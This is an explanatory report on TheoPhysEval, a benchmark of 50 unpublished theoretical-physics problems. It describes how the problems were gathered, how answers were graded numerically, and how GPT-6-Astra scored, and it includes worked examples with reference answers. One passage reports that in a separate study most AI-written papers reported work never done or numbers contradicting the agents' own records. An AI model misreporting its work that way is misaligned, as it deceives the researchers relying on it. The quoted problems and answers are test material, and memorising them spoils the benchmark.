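# TheoPhysEval: how physicists built and graded the 50-problem test that GPT-6-Astra nearly completed

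## What the test was and who made it

TheoPhysEval tests how well AI systems solve research problems in theoretical physics. It has 50 previously unpublished problems, each with a checkable answer. The paper reporting the results, also called *TheoPhysEval*, has 35 authors, most of them theoretical physicists. They released it on 12 October 2026 and revised it a month later. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran five systems on the problems. The best was OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which ran through OpenAI's Codex software and could search the web. It got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under 3 dollars a problem.

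The authors estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, and that an expert from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. They sort the problems into eleven themes and label each problem with its theme number and a letter. In problem 2e, two kinds of virus compete for the same bacteria, and the solver must work out how often each should lie dormant in its host. Problem 8b is about tetraquarks, particles made of four quarks.

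A few problems need no physics vocabulary. In the three-hole game (2d), two players sit in different holes out of three, neither knowing where the other is, and take turns ordering a strike on any hole. The solver must find each player's best strategy and expected score. Problem 5a is more typical. It concerns one-dimensional systems of fermions, the family of particles that includes the electron. The solver must give a construction with two adjustable parameters, then find the central charge (roughly, a count of the degrees of freedom that matter) of the theory at one special point.

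### Agents, harnesses and tokens

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, read files and, if allowed, search the web. For example, on problem 6a the agent has to write a Python program that calculates how electrons are arranged in boron and magnesium atoms, run it, and enter the resulting numbers in a file.

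The harness is the software around the model. It passes the model's commands to the computer and the computer's output back to the model, and it may also do a good deal of bookkeeping. Codex, for example, can let the model keep notes that survive when a long session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once. A model can also run in another company's harness. One of the five agents was GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running in Claude Code, a harness made by the American company Anthropic. A score on TheoPhysEval therefore measures a model and a harness together, and the authors acknowledge that other pairings might do better.

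Companies measure and price a model's use in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, with separate rates for text that the provider has stored from an earlier step. With web search on, Astra processed 37.4 million tokens over the 50 problems. About nine-tenths were stored text that it read again, and it wrote 0.92 million.

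The total bill was $116.28, or $2.33 a problem. At the list price, about $46 of that was for Astra's writing. Individual problems cost between $0.42 and $10.30, and the most expensive was 1c, on heavy particles carried around by a pair of vortices. These figures cover only tokens, not the rented machines that ran the agents' code or the time physicists spent writing the problems and solving them first, which was surely a much bigger cost.

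The answer key is the set of reference answers the authors used to grade the agents. For problem 2a, which compares two models of a fluctuating microbe population, the key contains only one number, the ratio between two sample volumes, to one decimal place.

A test is contaminated when its answers are in a model's training data or in sources the model can reach. If someone had worked through the three-hole game on a web forum, a model trained on that page could repeat the answer without solving anything, and a model with web search could look it up. Using unpublished problems guards against both. The agents could still read the surrounding literature. The physicists who built the test wanted to allow this, since a physicist who uses an agent as a research assistant has no reason to stop it from reading papers.

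### GPT-6-Astra and Codex

OpenAI released GPT-6-Astra (which the company writes as GPT-6 Astra, and this report shortens to Astra) in September 2026. It is a general-purpose model that OpenAI sells for office work, programming and operating a computer as much as for science. OpenAI offered it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and, through its programming interface, to developers. The physicists also ran it through that interface. Codex is a tool for writing software that OpenAI made generally available in October 2025, and it is not specific to physics.

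OpenAI reported that GPT-6-Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests agents on research workflows from several sciences, compared with 22.4% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores were reason to expect that it would do well on physics calculations, though perhaps not this well.

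On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning, the same page lists Astra at 57.2% with tools, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. TheoPhysEval did not include Fable 5.1 among its five agents and tested Anthropic's Opus 5.5 instead. Its ranking therefore covers only those five systems and does not show how Astra compares with the other models on sale that autumn.

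### The authors and their roles

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, traces TheoPhysEval to an experiment about six months before his November 2026 article. Suvrat Raju, a professor at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences (ICTS) in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he had expected, so he thought the experiment was worth repeating more formally. He and a colleague started asking other physicists for their own unpublished results.

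The models improved while the physicists were collecting problems. According to Kagan-Kans, Raju presented preliminary results at a colloquium in September showing that leading models solved about 60% of the problems. Once the set was complete, Astra scored in the high 80s on the first marking. Its score reached 98% only after several experts found errors in their own reference answers, according to a post by Raju that the economist Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*.

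By then the group had grown to 35 people at 19 institutions. Chandra and colleagues divide the work into three roles:

| Role | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 32 of the 35 authors | supplied the problems |
| Moderator | A. Ramesh Chandra, Aaghaz Mahajan, Ainesh Sanyal, Mianqi Wang | refined the problems and ran the test |
| Coordinator | Suvrat Raju (ICTS), Praneeth Netrapalli (Google DeepMind) | started and guided the project |

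The author list starts with the four moderators and ends with the two coordinators, with the other 29 names in alphabetical order between them. Since 32 people supplied problems, three of these six organisers must have done so too.

Many of the contributors are established specialists, and some of the problems are closely related to their own papers. Problem 1c, the vortex problem, is a variation on work that Saumav Kapoor, Divya Jaganathan and Rama Govindarajan published in the *Journal of Fluid Mechanics* in 2024. All three contributed to TheoPhysEval. Problem 10d asks about the Page time of a black hole, the moment when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. It draws on a paper by Raju, several colleagues and Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who is also a contributor. These connections are a strength, because few other people could have said with authority what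 the right answers were. They also mean that an agent with web search could read the papers a problem was based on, though it would not find the answer in them.

Netrapalli and Karch have possible conflicts of interest. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the five agents tested. It came third, solving 34 problems, behind two competitors' models, so the ranking shows no obvious sign that his position favored it. Kagan-Kans reports that OpenAI gives Karch a free high-tier ChatGPT subscription. Karch was also one of the experts whose reference answer turned out to be subtly wrong, and a physicist is unlikely to admit such an error just to help a sponsor.

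The TheoPhysEval team used AI agents to write the evaluation code, analyse the results and help with the manuscript. These agents included Astra, Gemini and Opus, which were also being tested. The reference answers, where AI involvement would have been most troubling, came from the contributors. When a model's objection led to a change, the expert revised the solution.

### What the authors set out to measure

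Chandra and colleagues wanted to know how well off-the-shelf agents can autonomously solve research-level problems with verifiable answers, without human hints. They say that solving such well-posed problems is only one aspect of physics research.

Two parts of this aim put the agents at a disadvantage. "Off-the-shelf" rules out the specialised harnesses that other groups have built for scientific work, so the test may understate what the same models could do with better tools. "Autonomously" means that the agent gets the problem and no further help, whereas physicists who use these systems for serious work read the output, point out what looks wrong and ask for another attempt. The authors believe that such feedback would substantially raise the accuracy of even the weakest agents they tested, but they did not measure its effect.

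The demand for verifiable answers works in the agents' favour, because somebody has already found each problem, judged it to be solvable and stated it precisely. The three-hole game, for example, comes with its rules and the quantity to compute, whereas a physicist doing research often has to work out first which problem is worth analysing.

The physicists who built TheoPhysEval wanted it to represent difficult problems that physicists actually run into. They decided against constructing problems adversarially, though they think doing so could have lowered the scores. That choice makes the 98% easier to interpret, at least for calculations of this type, because adversarial problems would have told a working physicist less about whether to hand a calculation over to a model.

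Anyone can repeat the test, because the problems and the configuration for running them are public on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. The physicists who built the test ask people to use the prompts posted there, since they lightly edited the versions in the paper for readability. They ran each agent through the full set only twice, once with web search and once without it, and they encourage reruns because a model's answers can vary from run to run. A rerun with Astra should cost a little over $100.

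Because the 50 problems have been published, they may appear in the training data of models trained after October 2026. A high score from one of those models will therefore be weaker evidence than Astra's.

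## How the problems were found and what made them research-level

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists in different areas of theoretical physics to contribute problems that met three criteria:

1. The problem relates to current physics research.
2. It has a known solution that is easy to verify but hard to guess.
3. Nobody can look the solution up, in the published literature or anywhere else.

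They also asked contributors not to publish their solutions in the near future.

These criteria are hard to satisfy together. A physicist who has just finished a calculation of current interest usually wants to publish it, but publishing it would have spoiled it for the test. In a blog post that Kagan-Kans quotes, Raju wrote that contributors had to "sacrifice potential publication elsewhere" or do a small research project just for the test.

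Some problems meet the second criterion better than others. Problem 9d, on quantum corrections to a scattering process, requires eight numbers, six of them accurate to within 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which nobody will guess by luck. Problem 8b, on tetraquarks, requires only the number of independent terms in a certain formula. In 7e, 7f and 7g, the solver has to decide whether two theories are equivalent and, if they are, find the minimum number of steps needed to turn one into the other. An agent that had narrowed such an answer down to a few whole numbers could pick the right one by chance. Lucky guesses might add a problem or two to a weak agent's score, but they cannot explain a score near 50.

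### Old notes and altered papers

A physicist could meet the criteria by searching their research notes for a result they had worked out but never bothered to publish. Raju's first informal experiment used a problem of this kind.

More often, contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed something in it. If the change is well chosen, the old answer doesn't help anyone find the new one. The contributor can get the new answer quickly by modifying working code, but anyone else has to find and understand the paper, rebuild the calculation in detail, and then adapt it.

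The change can be small, as in the vortex problem (1c). Around an ordinary vortex, the speed of the flow falls off as 1/r, where r is the distance from the centre. The problem changes this to 1/r^1.5, and the solver must find the size of the area from which heavy particles drift into certain stable orbits. The prompt links to the published paper. Problem 11f starts from a spacetime that other physicists described in 2016, which resembles a black hole but has no horizon. The problem sets the free parameters, and the solver must find the two lowest frequencies at which a field can oscillate there.

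The fermion problem (5a) stays closer to its source. It relies on the suspension construction, a method from a 2026 paper co-written by the contributor Abhishodh Prakash. In the expected solution, the solver starts with a single site whose ground state holds an odd number of fermions, places copies of it along a chain and pairs neighbouring sites in two alternative ways. The solver then has to find an instability at the special point and work out what it leads to.

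Some problems don't refer the solver to a paper. In Problem 1a, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the solver must find how widely spaced the first disturbances are at a height of one hundredth of the plate's length. The expected solution is a three-dimensional simulation of the flow, followed by some analysis of the velocities. Problem 11e, about how precisely a distant observer can measure the energy radiated by an astrophysical event, reads like a message to a colleague. The instruction to normalise two functions comes with the remark "I haven't done that".

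### "Turn-the-crank" problems and open questions

Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which the solver uses known techniques to generalise an existing result. The outcome is, strictly speaking, new and sometimes publishable, but it will not change the field. Supervisors often give such exercises to graduate students starting research, because working through one teaches them the literature and the methods. Some researchers also write papers like this, which their colleagues call incremental.

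A turn-the-crank problem can still be hard, but it doesn't require a new physical theory or much originality, because somebody has already shown that the method works on a similar case.

The set contains no important open questions, partly because the organisers, in fairness to the contributors, advised them to publish any important result directly. The other reason is that an open question has no known answer to check against. Raju told Kagan-Kans that one can keep asking agents about open research, "but that's not an evaluation".

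*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), which appeared a day after TheoPhysEval, tests agents on research that has no reference answer. An agent receives a scientific paper and an unpublished idea for continuing the work, and has to write a follow-up paper. The ideas came from scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories, who each listed conditions that a satisfactory follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent reported work it had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

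The two results are not directly comparable, because Welleck covered other fields, such as plasma physics and materials science, and required a paper to satisfy every condition on its list. But the gap between 0 out of 135 and 49 out of 50 is so wide that the choice of task must explain much of it.

### What "unpublished" covers

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao, Kvasiuk and colleagues, 2025) called its 57 problems in high-energy theory and cosmology novel in the sense that they did not come from public problem collections. TheoPhysEval is stricter and requires that the answers not be public either. Chandra and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, none of the 50 answers was available when they ran the agents.

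The standard applies to the answer, not the method. For the problems adapted from papers, most of the derivation is already published, and only the steps from the published case to the altered one are missing. An agent or a physicist who knows the paper well therefore starts with much of the work done. Because both have this advantage, these problems seem a fair test of research skill, though they test adapting work more than inventing it.

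The electronic structure problems are an odd case. Problem 6a, on boron and magnesium atoms, is a textbook calculation, and the US standards agency NIST publishes a table of total energies and energy levels for these atoms. The agent must compare its results with the table, but the comparison does not count towards the grade. The grade depends on other quantities, such as the density of electrons at the nucleus, which the agent cannot copy from the table. Problem 6d, the last in the series, uses a crystal structure that came from a computer search and is in no public database, so there is no published value to retrieve.

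A more serious difficulty is that some contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues say they cannot rule out a leak. A physicist who works through a problem with a chatbot gives the question, and often the answer, to the company that runs the model. The company may later train on that text, depending on its policies and the user's settings. A large effect is unlikely for Astra, at least from work done specially for the test, because Raju's first experiment came only about four months before Astra's release. That left little time for a conversation to reach the training data. But a contributor might have discussed an older result with a chatbot much earlier.

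AI help also makes the reference answers less independent. If a model helped an expert reach an answer and a related model then gives the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than if the expert had worked alone, because the two models may share a mistake. The authors do not identify which problems involved AI help, so readers cannot exclude them and recalculate the score.

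Problem 10a is to find what fraction of the energy arriving at a certain kind of interface passes through it. Other physicists published a solution as part of a broader study, but only after the runs had finished, so it could not have affected the scores. An unpublished calculation of current interest may not stay unpublished for long, because somebody else may be about to do it. Chandra and colleagues expect more of the solutions to appear in the literature soon.

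### The eleven themes

| No. | Theme | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classical physics | 5 | Disturbances in the flow over a flat plate (1a) |
| 2 | Stochastic processes and biological physics | 5 | The lowest point of a rescaled random walk (2c) |
| 3 | Nonequilibrium statistical mechanics | 3 | The strain below which a model glass stays frozen (3b) |
| 4 | Lattice theories | 3 | The energy of repelling electrons on a grid (4c) |
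| 5 | Quantum phases of matter | 5 | The energy levels of a cluster of 18 spins (5e) |
| 6 | Electronic structure theory | 4 | Electron energies in a magnesium–boron crystal (6d) |
| 7 | Quantum field theory | 7 | Whether two theories are equivalent (7e) |
| 8 | Particle physics | 2 | The rate at which axions turn into photons in a solid (8a) |
| 9 | Scattering amplitudes | 5 | A series for π from a string-theory formula (9a) |
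| 10 | Holography and entanglement | 5 | The Page time of a black string (10d) |
| 11 | Gravitation and cosmology | 6 | Fluctuations in measured radiation energy (11e) |

Themes 7 to 11, which cover particles, fields and gravity, make up exactly half of the set. Nuclear physics, plasma physics and atomic physics have no theme of their own.

Chandra and colleagues give two reasons for the uneven spread. The first is that the organisers invited people they knew. The author list supports this, since 22 of the 35 authors give an Indian institution as an affiliation, and eight of those are at ICTS, where Raju works. The second is that quantum field theory produces many hard calculations with checkable answers, while some other fields produce few. Inviting physicists at random would not have removed this second skew, because fields where progress depends on choosing a good approximation or interpreting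 messy data will always have fewer problems that suit a test like this one.

Some of the 50 problems also overlap. Problems 7e, 7f and 7g ask the same question about three different pairs of theories. The four electronic structure problems build on one another. Problems 7c and 9e use the same collision with the same three extra photons, 1d and 1e use the same modified version of electromagnetism, and 5c and 5d study two versions of one model. Counting each of these groups once leaves about 42 separate set-ups, which is still a very broad range. The authors doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and they think a single expert might often struggle to attempt everything within one theme.

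### A worked example: the Page time of a black string

Chandra and colleagues deliberately kept Problem 10d to two sentences. The setup is a black string in AdS₄ with two branes, each at an angle of π/10 from the vertical. The solver is given the surfaces to compare and must find the Page time in units where the temperature is 1/(2π).

AdS₄ is four-dimensional anti-de Sitter space, a spacetime with constant negative curvature. Theorists use it because of holography, the idea that a theory of gravity inside such a space is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on its boundary. A brane here is a surface where the spacetime ends. The two branes are arranged like the covers of a partly open book, and the defect is the line where they meet. A black string is a black hole stretched along one direction, so that its horizon runs from one brane to the other.

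Holography also makes the entropy of one part of the quantum system proportional to the area of the smallest surface that separates it from the rest. Problem 10d has two candidates for this surface. One runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays constant. The other runs from the defect through the horizon to a matching defect on the far side, and its area grows with time because the interior of the black hole stretches. The surface through the horizon is smaller at first, so the entropy grows with its area. Once that area exceeds the area of the surface ending on the brane, the entropy stays constant. The Page time is when the two areas are equal.

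The expected solution has four steps. The solver first finds the paper behind the problem, *Information Transfer with a Gravitating Bath* (2021), which treats a similar case in five dimensions, explains the vocabulary and supplies the equations.

The next step is to adapt those equations to four dimensions. In one convenient set of coordinates the geometry is

ds² = [−h dt² + du²/h + dx² + u² dμ²] / (u² sin² μ)

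In terms of the book, x runs along the spine, u is the distance from the spine, and μ is the angle at which a page stands. The function h is zero at the horizon, u = 1. In five dimensions, h = 1 − u³ and there are two directions x along the spine, while in four dimensions, h = 1 − u² and there is only one. The temperature is the steepness of h at the horizon divided by 4π, so it is 3/(4π) in five dimensions and 2/(4π) = 1/(2π) in four, which is the value in the problem.

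The area formula changes too. For a surface that ends on a brane, the area per unit length of spine in four dimensions is

∫ √(1/h + u² μ′²) / (u sin μ)² du

where μ′ is the rate at which the angle changes with u. In five dimensions the power in the denominator is 3 instead of 2. None of this is difficult for someone who knows the subject, but a solver who changes one of these exponents and forgets another will get a perfectly reasonable-looking wrong number. Three of the five agents failed on this problem, two of them because they used the five-dimensional formulas.

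The solver then writes a program to find the surface with the smallest area. The resulting differential equation has no closed-form solution, and it breaks down at the ends of the range, because 1/u² becomes infinite at the defect and 1/h at the horizon. A program cannot start at such a point, so the solver usually works out an approximate solution close to it and starts the program from there. Near the defect, the surface in four dimensions follows μ = π/2 + c u², where c is an unknown constant. (In five dimensions the deviation from π/2 grows as u³.) The program finds c with a shooting method. It guesses a value, follows the surface outwards, and repeats this with different values of c until the surface meets the brane at a right angle, as the smallest surface must.

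In the last step, the solver finds the time at which the two areas match. Both areas are infinite because the geometry blows up at the defect, but the solver needs only their difference, which is finite.

Raju needed about a day to adapt the old calculation and carry out the new one accurately. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents, only a few experts had both the physics and the numerical skills to solve this problem, and that those experts would have needed several days. They say a physicist working with a leading agent can now solve it quickly, perhaps with a few hints.

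### A worked example: a fluctuating microbe population

Problem 2a is at the other end of the scale, and a reader with some calculus can follow it to the answer. It concerns a population of microbes whose size X changes according to

dX = X [1 − (X/K)^θ] dt + √σ X dW

The first term describes growth that slows as the population becomes crowded. K sets the size at which growth stops, and θ sets how abruptly crowding slows growth. The second term is random noise from the environment, with strength σ. The problem compares θ = 1, the standard logistic model from ecology, with θ = 2. In each case the solver must choose K and σ so that the population has a long-run mean of 1 and a variance of 1.

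A biologist then takes a sample of volume V and detects the species if the sample contains at least one cell. The solver has to find the volume that gives a 95% chance of detection in each model and report the ratio of the second volume to the first.

The calculation begins with the stationary density p(x), which describes how much of its time the population spends near each size x. In the long run there is no net flow of probability towards larger or smaller sizes, so the drift from the growth term must balance the spreading from the noise:

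x [1 − (x/K)^θ] p = ½ d/dx (σ x² p)

Solving this equation gives

p(x) ∝ x^(2/σ − 2) · exp[−(2/(θσ)) (x/K)^θ]

The total probability is finite only if σ is below 2, which is why the problem imposes that limit.

For θ = 1 this is a gamma distribution. A mean and variance of 1 require σ = 1 and K = 2, so the power of x disappears and the density is e^(−x). A sample of volume V from a population of size x contains no cells with probability e^(−Vx). Averaged over the density, the chance of missing the species is 1/(1 + V). Detecting the species with probability 0.95 therefore requires 1 − 1/(1 + V) = 0.95, which gives V = 19.

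For θ = 2 the condition on the mean and variance has no neat solution. Solving it numerically gives σ ≈ 1.26 and K ≈ 2.32, and the density becomes

p(x) ∝ x^(−0.41) · exp(−0.147 x²)

Averaging e^(−Vx) over this density and setting the result to 0.05 gives V ≈ 61.3, so the ratio is 61.3/19 ≈ 3.2.

The two volumes differ because the second population is close to extinction much more often. It is below a twentieth of its average size about 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the first, and in those periods only a large sample will contain a cell. A careless solver might expect the volumes to be nearly equal because the two populations have the same average size and variance.

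All five agents solved this problem, with and without web search. A graduate student who has taken a course on random processes could probably solve it in an afternoon.

### How hard "research-level" is

The label therefore covers a wide range. In Problem 11a, the solver is given four equations for the region near a black hole's horizon and must find a more general version. The final numbers then follow from a quadratic equation. Problems 6a to 6d together require writing a working program from scratch to compute the electronic structure of a crystal at 512 points on a grid. Without AI, that would surely take most specialists far longer than a day. The figure of about a day is for a typical problem, and the authors do not publish a time for each one.

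It is also an estimate. Raju's day on the black string is the only timing the paper gives for a particular problem, and he had worked on the original calculation. No physicists sat the test, so nobody knows how long the problems would take a physicist outside the group of contributors, or how often that physicist would get them right. After looking through the problems, the authors also judged that theirs are on average more advanced than those in other collections of theoretical physics problems. They are well qualified to judge this, but they were comparing other people's problems with their own.

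Chandra and colleagues conclude that some leading models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations, even in specialised topics, but there is no human score to test this against. The claim is easy to believe for speed and breadth. Comparing accuracy directly would require experts who had not written the problems to attempt them without AI, under a time limit. With two experts per problem and a day per attempt, that would take 100 days of work by people who are hard to recruit, so it is understandable that the organisers didn't do it. The closest substitute is the record of the contributors, several of whose reference answers turned out to contain errors even though they already knew the calculations.

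The organisers also had to decide whether to keep problems that AI solved easily. Many designers of AI tests try each candidate problem on current models and discard the ones the models solve. This adversarial selection keeps scores low and leaves room for later models to improve. But a model scores zero on a test made only of problems it failed, however good it is at the subject, and those problems may be unusual in ways that have little to do with physics, such as ambiguous wording.

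Chandra and colleagues asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of but did not reject any merely because an agent could solve them, so a high score was possible from the start. The test is slightly less representative of theoretical physics than they intended, because the problems are not a random sample of physicists' work. Asking for hard problems raised the difficulty, and requiring checkable answers limited the kinds of problems experts could submit.

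Because of this choice, the test has almost no room to measure further improvement. When Kagan-Kans asked Raju about a second version, Raju said there wouldn't be one, because the contributors had already given "the hardest problems they could". He thinks this kind of well-defined calculation has more or less reached its limit.

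## How an answer was graded as right or wrong

Some of the 50 problems end in a number, like the Page time of the black string (10d), and a short program can compare that number with the answer key. But many calculations in theoretical physics end in a formula, and it can be hard to tell whether two formulas are equivalent.

Problem 3a is a small example. Physicists who simulate a fluid under shear often add an artificial friction term, called a thermostat, to keep the fluid's kinetic energy constant. The solver has to work out how one part of this term, α, changes with time, given its starting value C₀ and its initial rate of change C₁. One way to write the answer is

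α(t) = (C₀ + Bt) / (1 + 2C₀t + Bt²), with B = C₁ + 2C₀²

Another is

α(t) = ½ d/dt ln(1 + 2C₀t + Bt²)

The two expressions are equal at all times, but a program that compares them symbol by symbol would find little in common. Notation makes the comparison harder, because physicists and agents often use different letters for the same quantity.

Software that compares formulas by fixed rules can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the answer key. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the grading of six existing tests. In one problem, a rope ties three balls together and a fourth ball sits on top. The key gives the tension in the rope as √6 P/18, where P is the weight of a ball, and the model answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's answer, but the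 grading software gave the model no credit.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5% on PHYBench, the test with the rope problem, and 90.2% after the physicists removed flawed questions and changed the grading method. They reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts, so they could not have caught wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Even so, the gap of more than 60 points shows that the original score was a poor measure of the model's ability in physics.

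### A language model as judge

The new grading method used a language model as judge. This kind of judge receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and checks whether the two answers match. *PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad-level physics, uses three such judges, which can also mark a multi-part answer as partly correct.

Chandra and colleagues considered a more careful version, in which a language-model judge rewrites the agent's formula in standard notation and an algebra program then checks whether it equals the reference formula. They decided against it because the judge would add its own errors.

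Two papers from other areas give a rough idea of how many grading errors to expect. In *SanSi* (2026), a language model graded 500 answers to general questions twice, with the instructions reworded the second time, and reached the same right-or-wrong verdict on 98.0% of them. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), two different models gave identical grades to 99.25% of 2,000 answers. Both figures measure agreement, and two graders can make the same mistake. The answers in these papers were also probably easier to compare than a page-long formula from quantum field theory. Even an error rate of 1% or 2% would mean 0.5 to 1 misgraded problem out of 50, which is tolerable for most purposes but significant here because Astra missed only one problem.

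A judge also tends to accept the reference answer it is given. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 82 physics solutions that contained an error and ended in a wrong answer. The models usually reported an error when the prompt stated the right answer. When the prompt instead presented the solution's wrong answer as known to be correct, they reported an error 66 percentage points less often. They also did so less often than when they had no reference answer.

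A program that compares two numbers also can't detect errors in the answer key, and the TheoPhysEval key contained some at first. But people are unlikely to mistake the program's result for an independent check of the physics.

### Numerical conversion

Chandra and colleagues used numerical conversion. They added specific values to each question whose answer was a formula, so that the agent had to report a number. In Problem 3a, the values are C₀ = 0.75, C₁ = 0.25 and t = 2, which give B = 1.375 and α = 3.5/9.5, or about 0.368. Every correct way of writing the formula gives the same number, whatever letters the agent used.

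Problem 8a, on axions, is the authors' own example. Axions are hypothetical light particles that could turn into photons.

| Original question | Addition |
|---|---|
| Find the rate at which axions turn into photons by scattering off the electrons in a solid. The solid is non-magnetic and at zero temperature, and there is no external electric field. Consider both relativistic and non-relativistic axions. | Assume that the solid absorbs energy only at 16.6 eV. Take a coupling of 10⁻¹⁰ GeV⁻¹, a refractive index of 1.5 and an axion speed of one thousandth of the speed of light. Give the non-relativistic rate for axion masses of 25 eV and 15 eV. |

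The answer to the original question is a formula containing the solid's dielectric function, which describes how the solid responds to an electric field. The addition replaces this general function with a single sharp spike:

Im[−1/ε(ω, q)] = (π/2) ω_p δ(ω − ω_p), with ω_p = 16.6 eV

The integral over energies then reduces to a single value, and the rest is arithmetic.

The two masses are well chosen because a solver who puts them into the formula without considering energy conservation could easily get the second rate wrong. A slow axion with a mass of 25 eV can give 16.6 eV to the electrons and leave 8.4 eV for the photon. One with a mass of 15 eV doesn't have enough energy to do this, so its rate should be zero.

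The physicists supplied values for irrelevant quantities as well as relevant ones, so the list doesn't reveal which quantities belong in the formula.

Some conversions combine several results into one number. Problem 9b is about a condition that certain scattering amplitudes obey. The solver derives two relations and uses them to find two missing coefficients, 3.25 and 26/27. The final answer is 108 times the first coefficient plus 67 times the second, or about 415.5. The weights 108 and 67 make it unlikely that a solver with only one correct coefficient will get the right total, and they have no physical meaning.

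Conversion can also narrow what a question tests. The original axion problem covers relativistic (fast) and slow axions, but both graded numbers are for slow ones, so an agent could get the relativistic formula completely wrong and still pass.

### A worked example: the geometry near a horizon

In Problem 11a, the values in the addition look strange at first. Close to the horizon of certain charged black holes, four-dimensional spacetime splits into two two-dimensional surfaces. One includes the time direction and has radius L. The other is a sphere of radius R. The question gives the conditions that the two radii satisfy, including

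V − 2/R² + V_BH/R⁴ = 0

−2/L² = V − V_BH/R⁴

Here V is the potential energy of some background fields, and V_BH depends on the charges of the black hole.

The solver has to extend these conditions to surfaces with other kinds of curvature. Two labels describe the possibilities, k for the surface with time and k′ for the other one. Each label can be −1, 0 or 1, for negative, zero or positive curvature. The curvatures are then k/L² and k′/R². In the original case k is −1 and k′ is 1, so the solver can see where each curvature enters the equations and put the labels in:

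V − 2k′/R² + V_BH/R⁴ = 0

2k/L² = V − V_BH/R⁴

The addition sets V = 3/4, V_BH = 1, k = 3 and k′ = 2. Multiplying the first equation by R⁴ gives a quadratic equation for R²:

¾R⁴ − 4R² + 1 = 0

Its solutions are R² ≈ 5.070 and R² ≈ 0.263. The second can be ruled out because it makes the right-hand side of the second equation about −13.7, which would require a negative L². Substituting R² ≈ 5.070 instead gives 6/L² ≈ 0.711, so L² ≈ 8.44. The answer is R ≈ 2.252 and L ≈ 2.905.

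But the question has just restricted k and k′ to −1, 0 and 1. The values 3 and 2 break that rule, so the final numbers don't describe any of the geometries in the question.

The values 3 and 2 make a better test than the permitted values k = k′ = 1, because a solver who leaves either label out of the formulas gets a wrong answer. With k = k′ = 1, the answer would have been R = √2 and L = 2. A solver might guess these numbers, or get them after leaving out both labels, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

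A careful solver might reject the question as inconsistent, but none of the five agents did. All five got both numbers right, with and without web search.

### Tolerances and answer sheets

A grader that compares numbers also needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the answer key that still counts as correct. Tolerances in TheoPhysEval vary widely. In the three problems on lattice theories (4a to 4c), an answer can be off by about 1%, while some of the numbers in Problem 9d must be correct to about ten decimal places.

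The four electronic structure problems have the most detailed rules. The agent builds a program in stages, from single atoms to a crystal, and fills in an answer sheet for each stage. The sheet is a text file with a fixed list of quantities, and the agent may not add, remove or rename any lines. Energies are in hartrees, an atomic unit equal to about 27.2 eV.

| Problem | What the agent calculates | Values to fill in | Allowed error |
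|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | The electrons in single boron and magnesium atoms | 14 | 10⁻⁵, as a fraction of the value for the density at the nucleus |
| 6b | Pseudopotentials, which replace a nucleus and its inner electrons with a smoother force | 27 | 10⁻⁶ for coefficients and charges, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ hartree for potentials |
| 6c | Whether a common simplification of the pseudopotentials creates a false energy level | 33 | 10⁻⁵ hartree for most energies, with an exact YES or NO on the false level |
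| 6d | The electrons in a magnesium–boron crystal | 27 | 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ hartree for energies, with exact counts |

Two competent physicists would not normally agree to this precision, because they would make slightly different choices. The questions therefore specify almost every choice. For example, two standard formulas for the electron correlation energy give results that differ by more than the tolerance, so the agent has to use the one specified. The instructions for Problem 6d also specify the grid, the energy cut-offs and how electrons fill the levels, and the agent may not substitute values it considers better. This makes the marking fair, but it removes some of the judgement a physicist would need for such a calculation.

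The agent must also write a report showing, among other things, that its results converge as the grid becomes finer. Under the instructions for 6a, a single number from a single grid "will not be accepted", but this part of the work doesn't count towards the grade.

Each of the four problems counts as one of the 50, even though each depends on the one before. GLM 5.3 passed all four without web search. In its run with web search, it made a sign error early on, carried it through the series and failed all four, which seems to have lowered its score by 8 percentage points.

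An agent can also fail a problem by not submitting an answer. The time limit was eight hours for most problems and 20 hours for the electronic structure series. Opus 5.5 kept hitting its maximum output length on Problem 7a, a long calculation in quantum field theory, and produced no valid answer in its run with web search. It solved the problem without web search, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability in physics.

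### Answers short enough to guess

Chandra and colleagues say that numerical conversion produces decimal numbers or sequences of whole numbers that are hard to guess. At least five problems don't fit this description well: the tetraquark count (8b), the three comparisons of theories (7e to 7g) and Problem 5b. The answer to 5b is the type of transition a magnet-like system goes through between two ordered states, such as abrupt or continuous, and there are only a few types to choose from.

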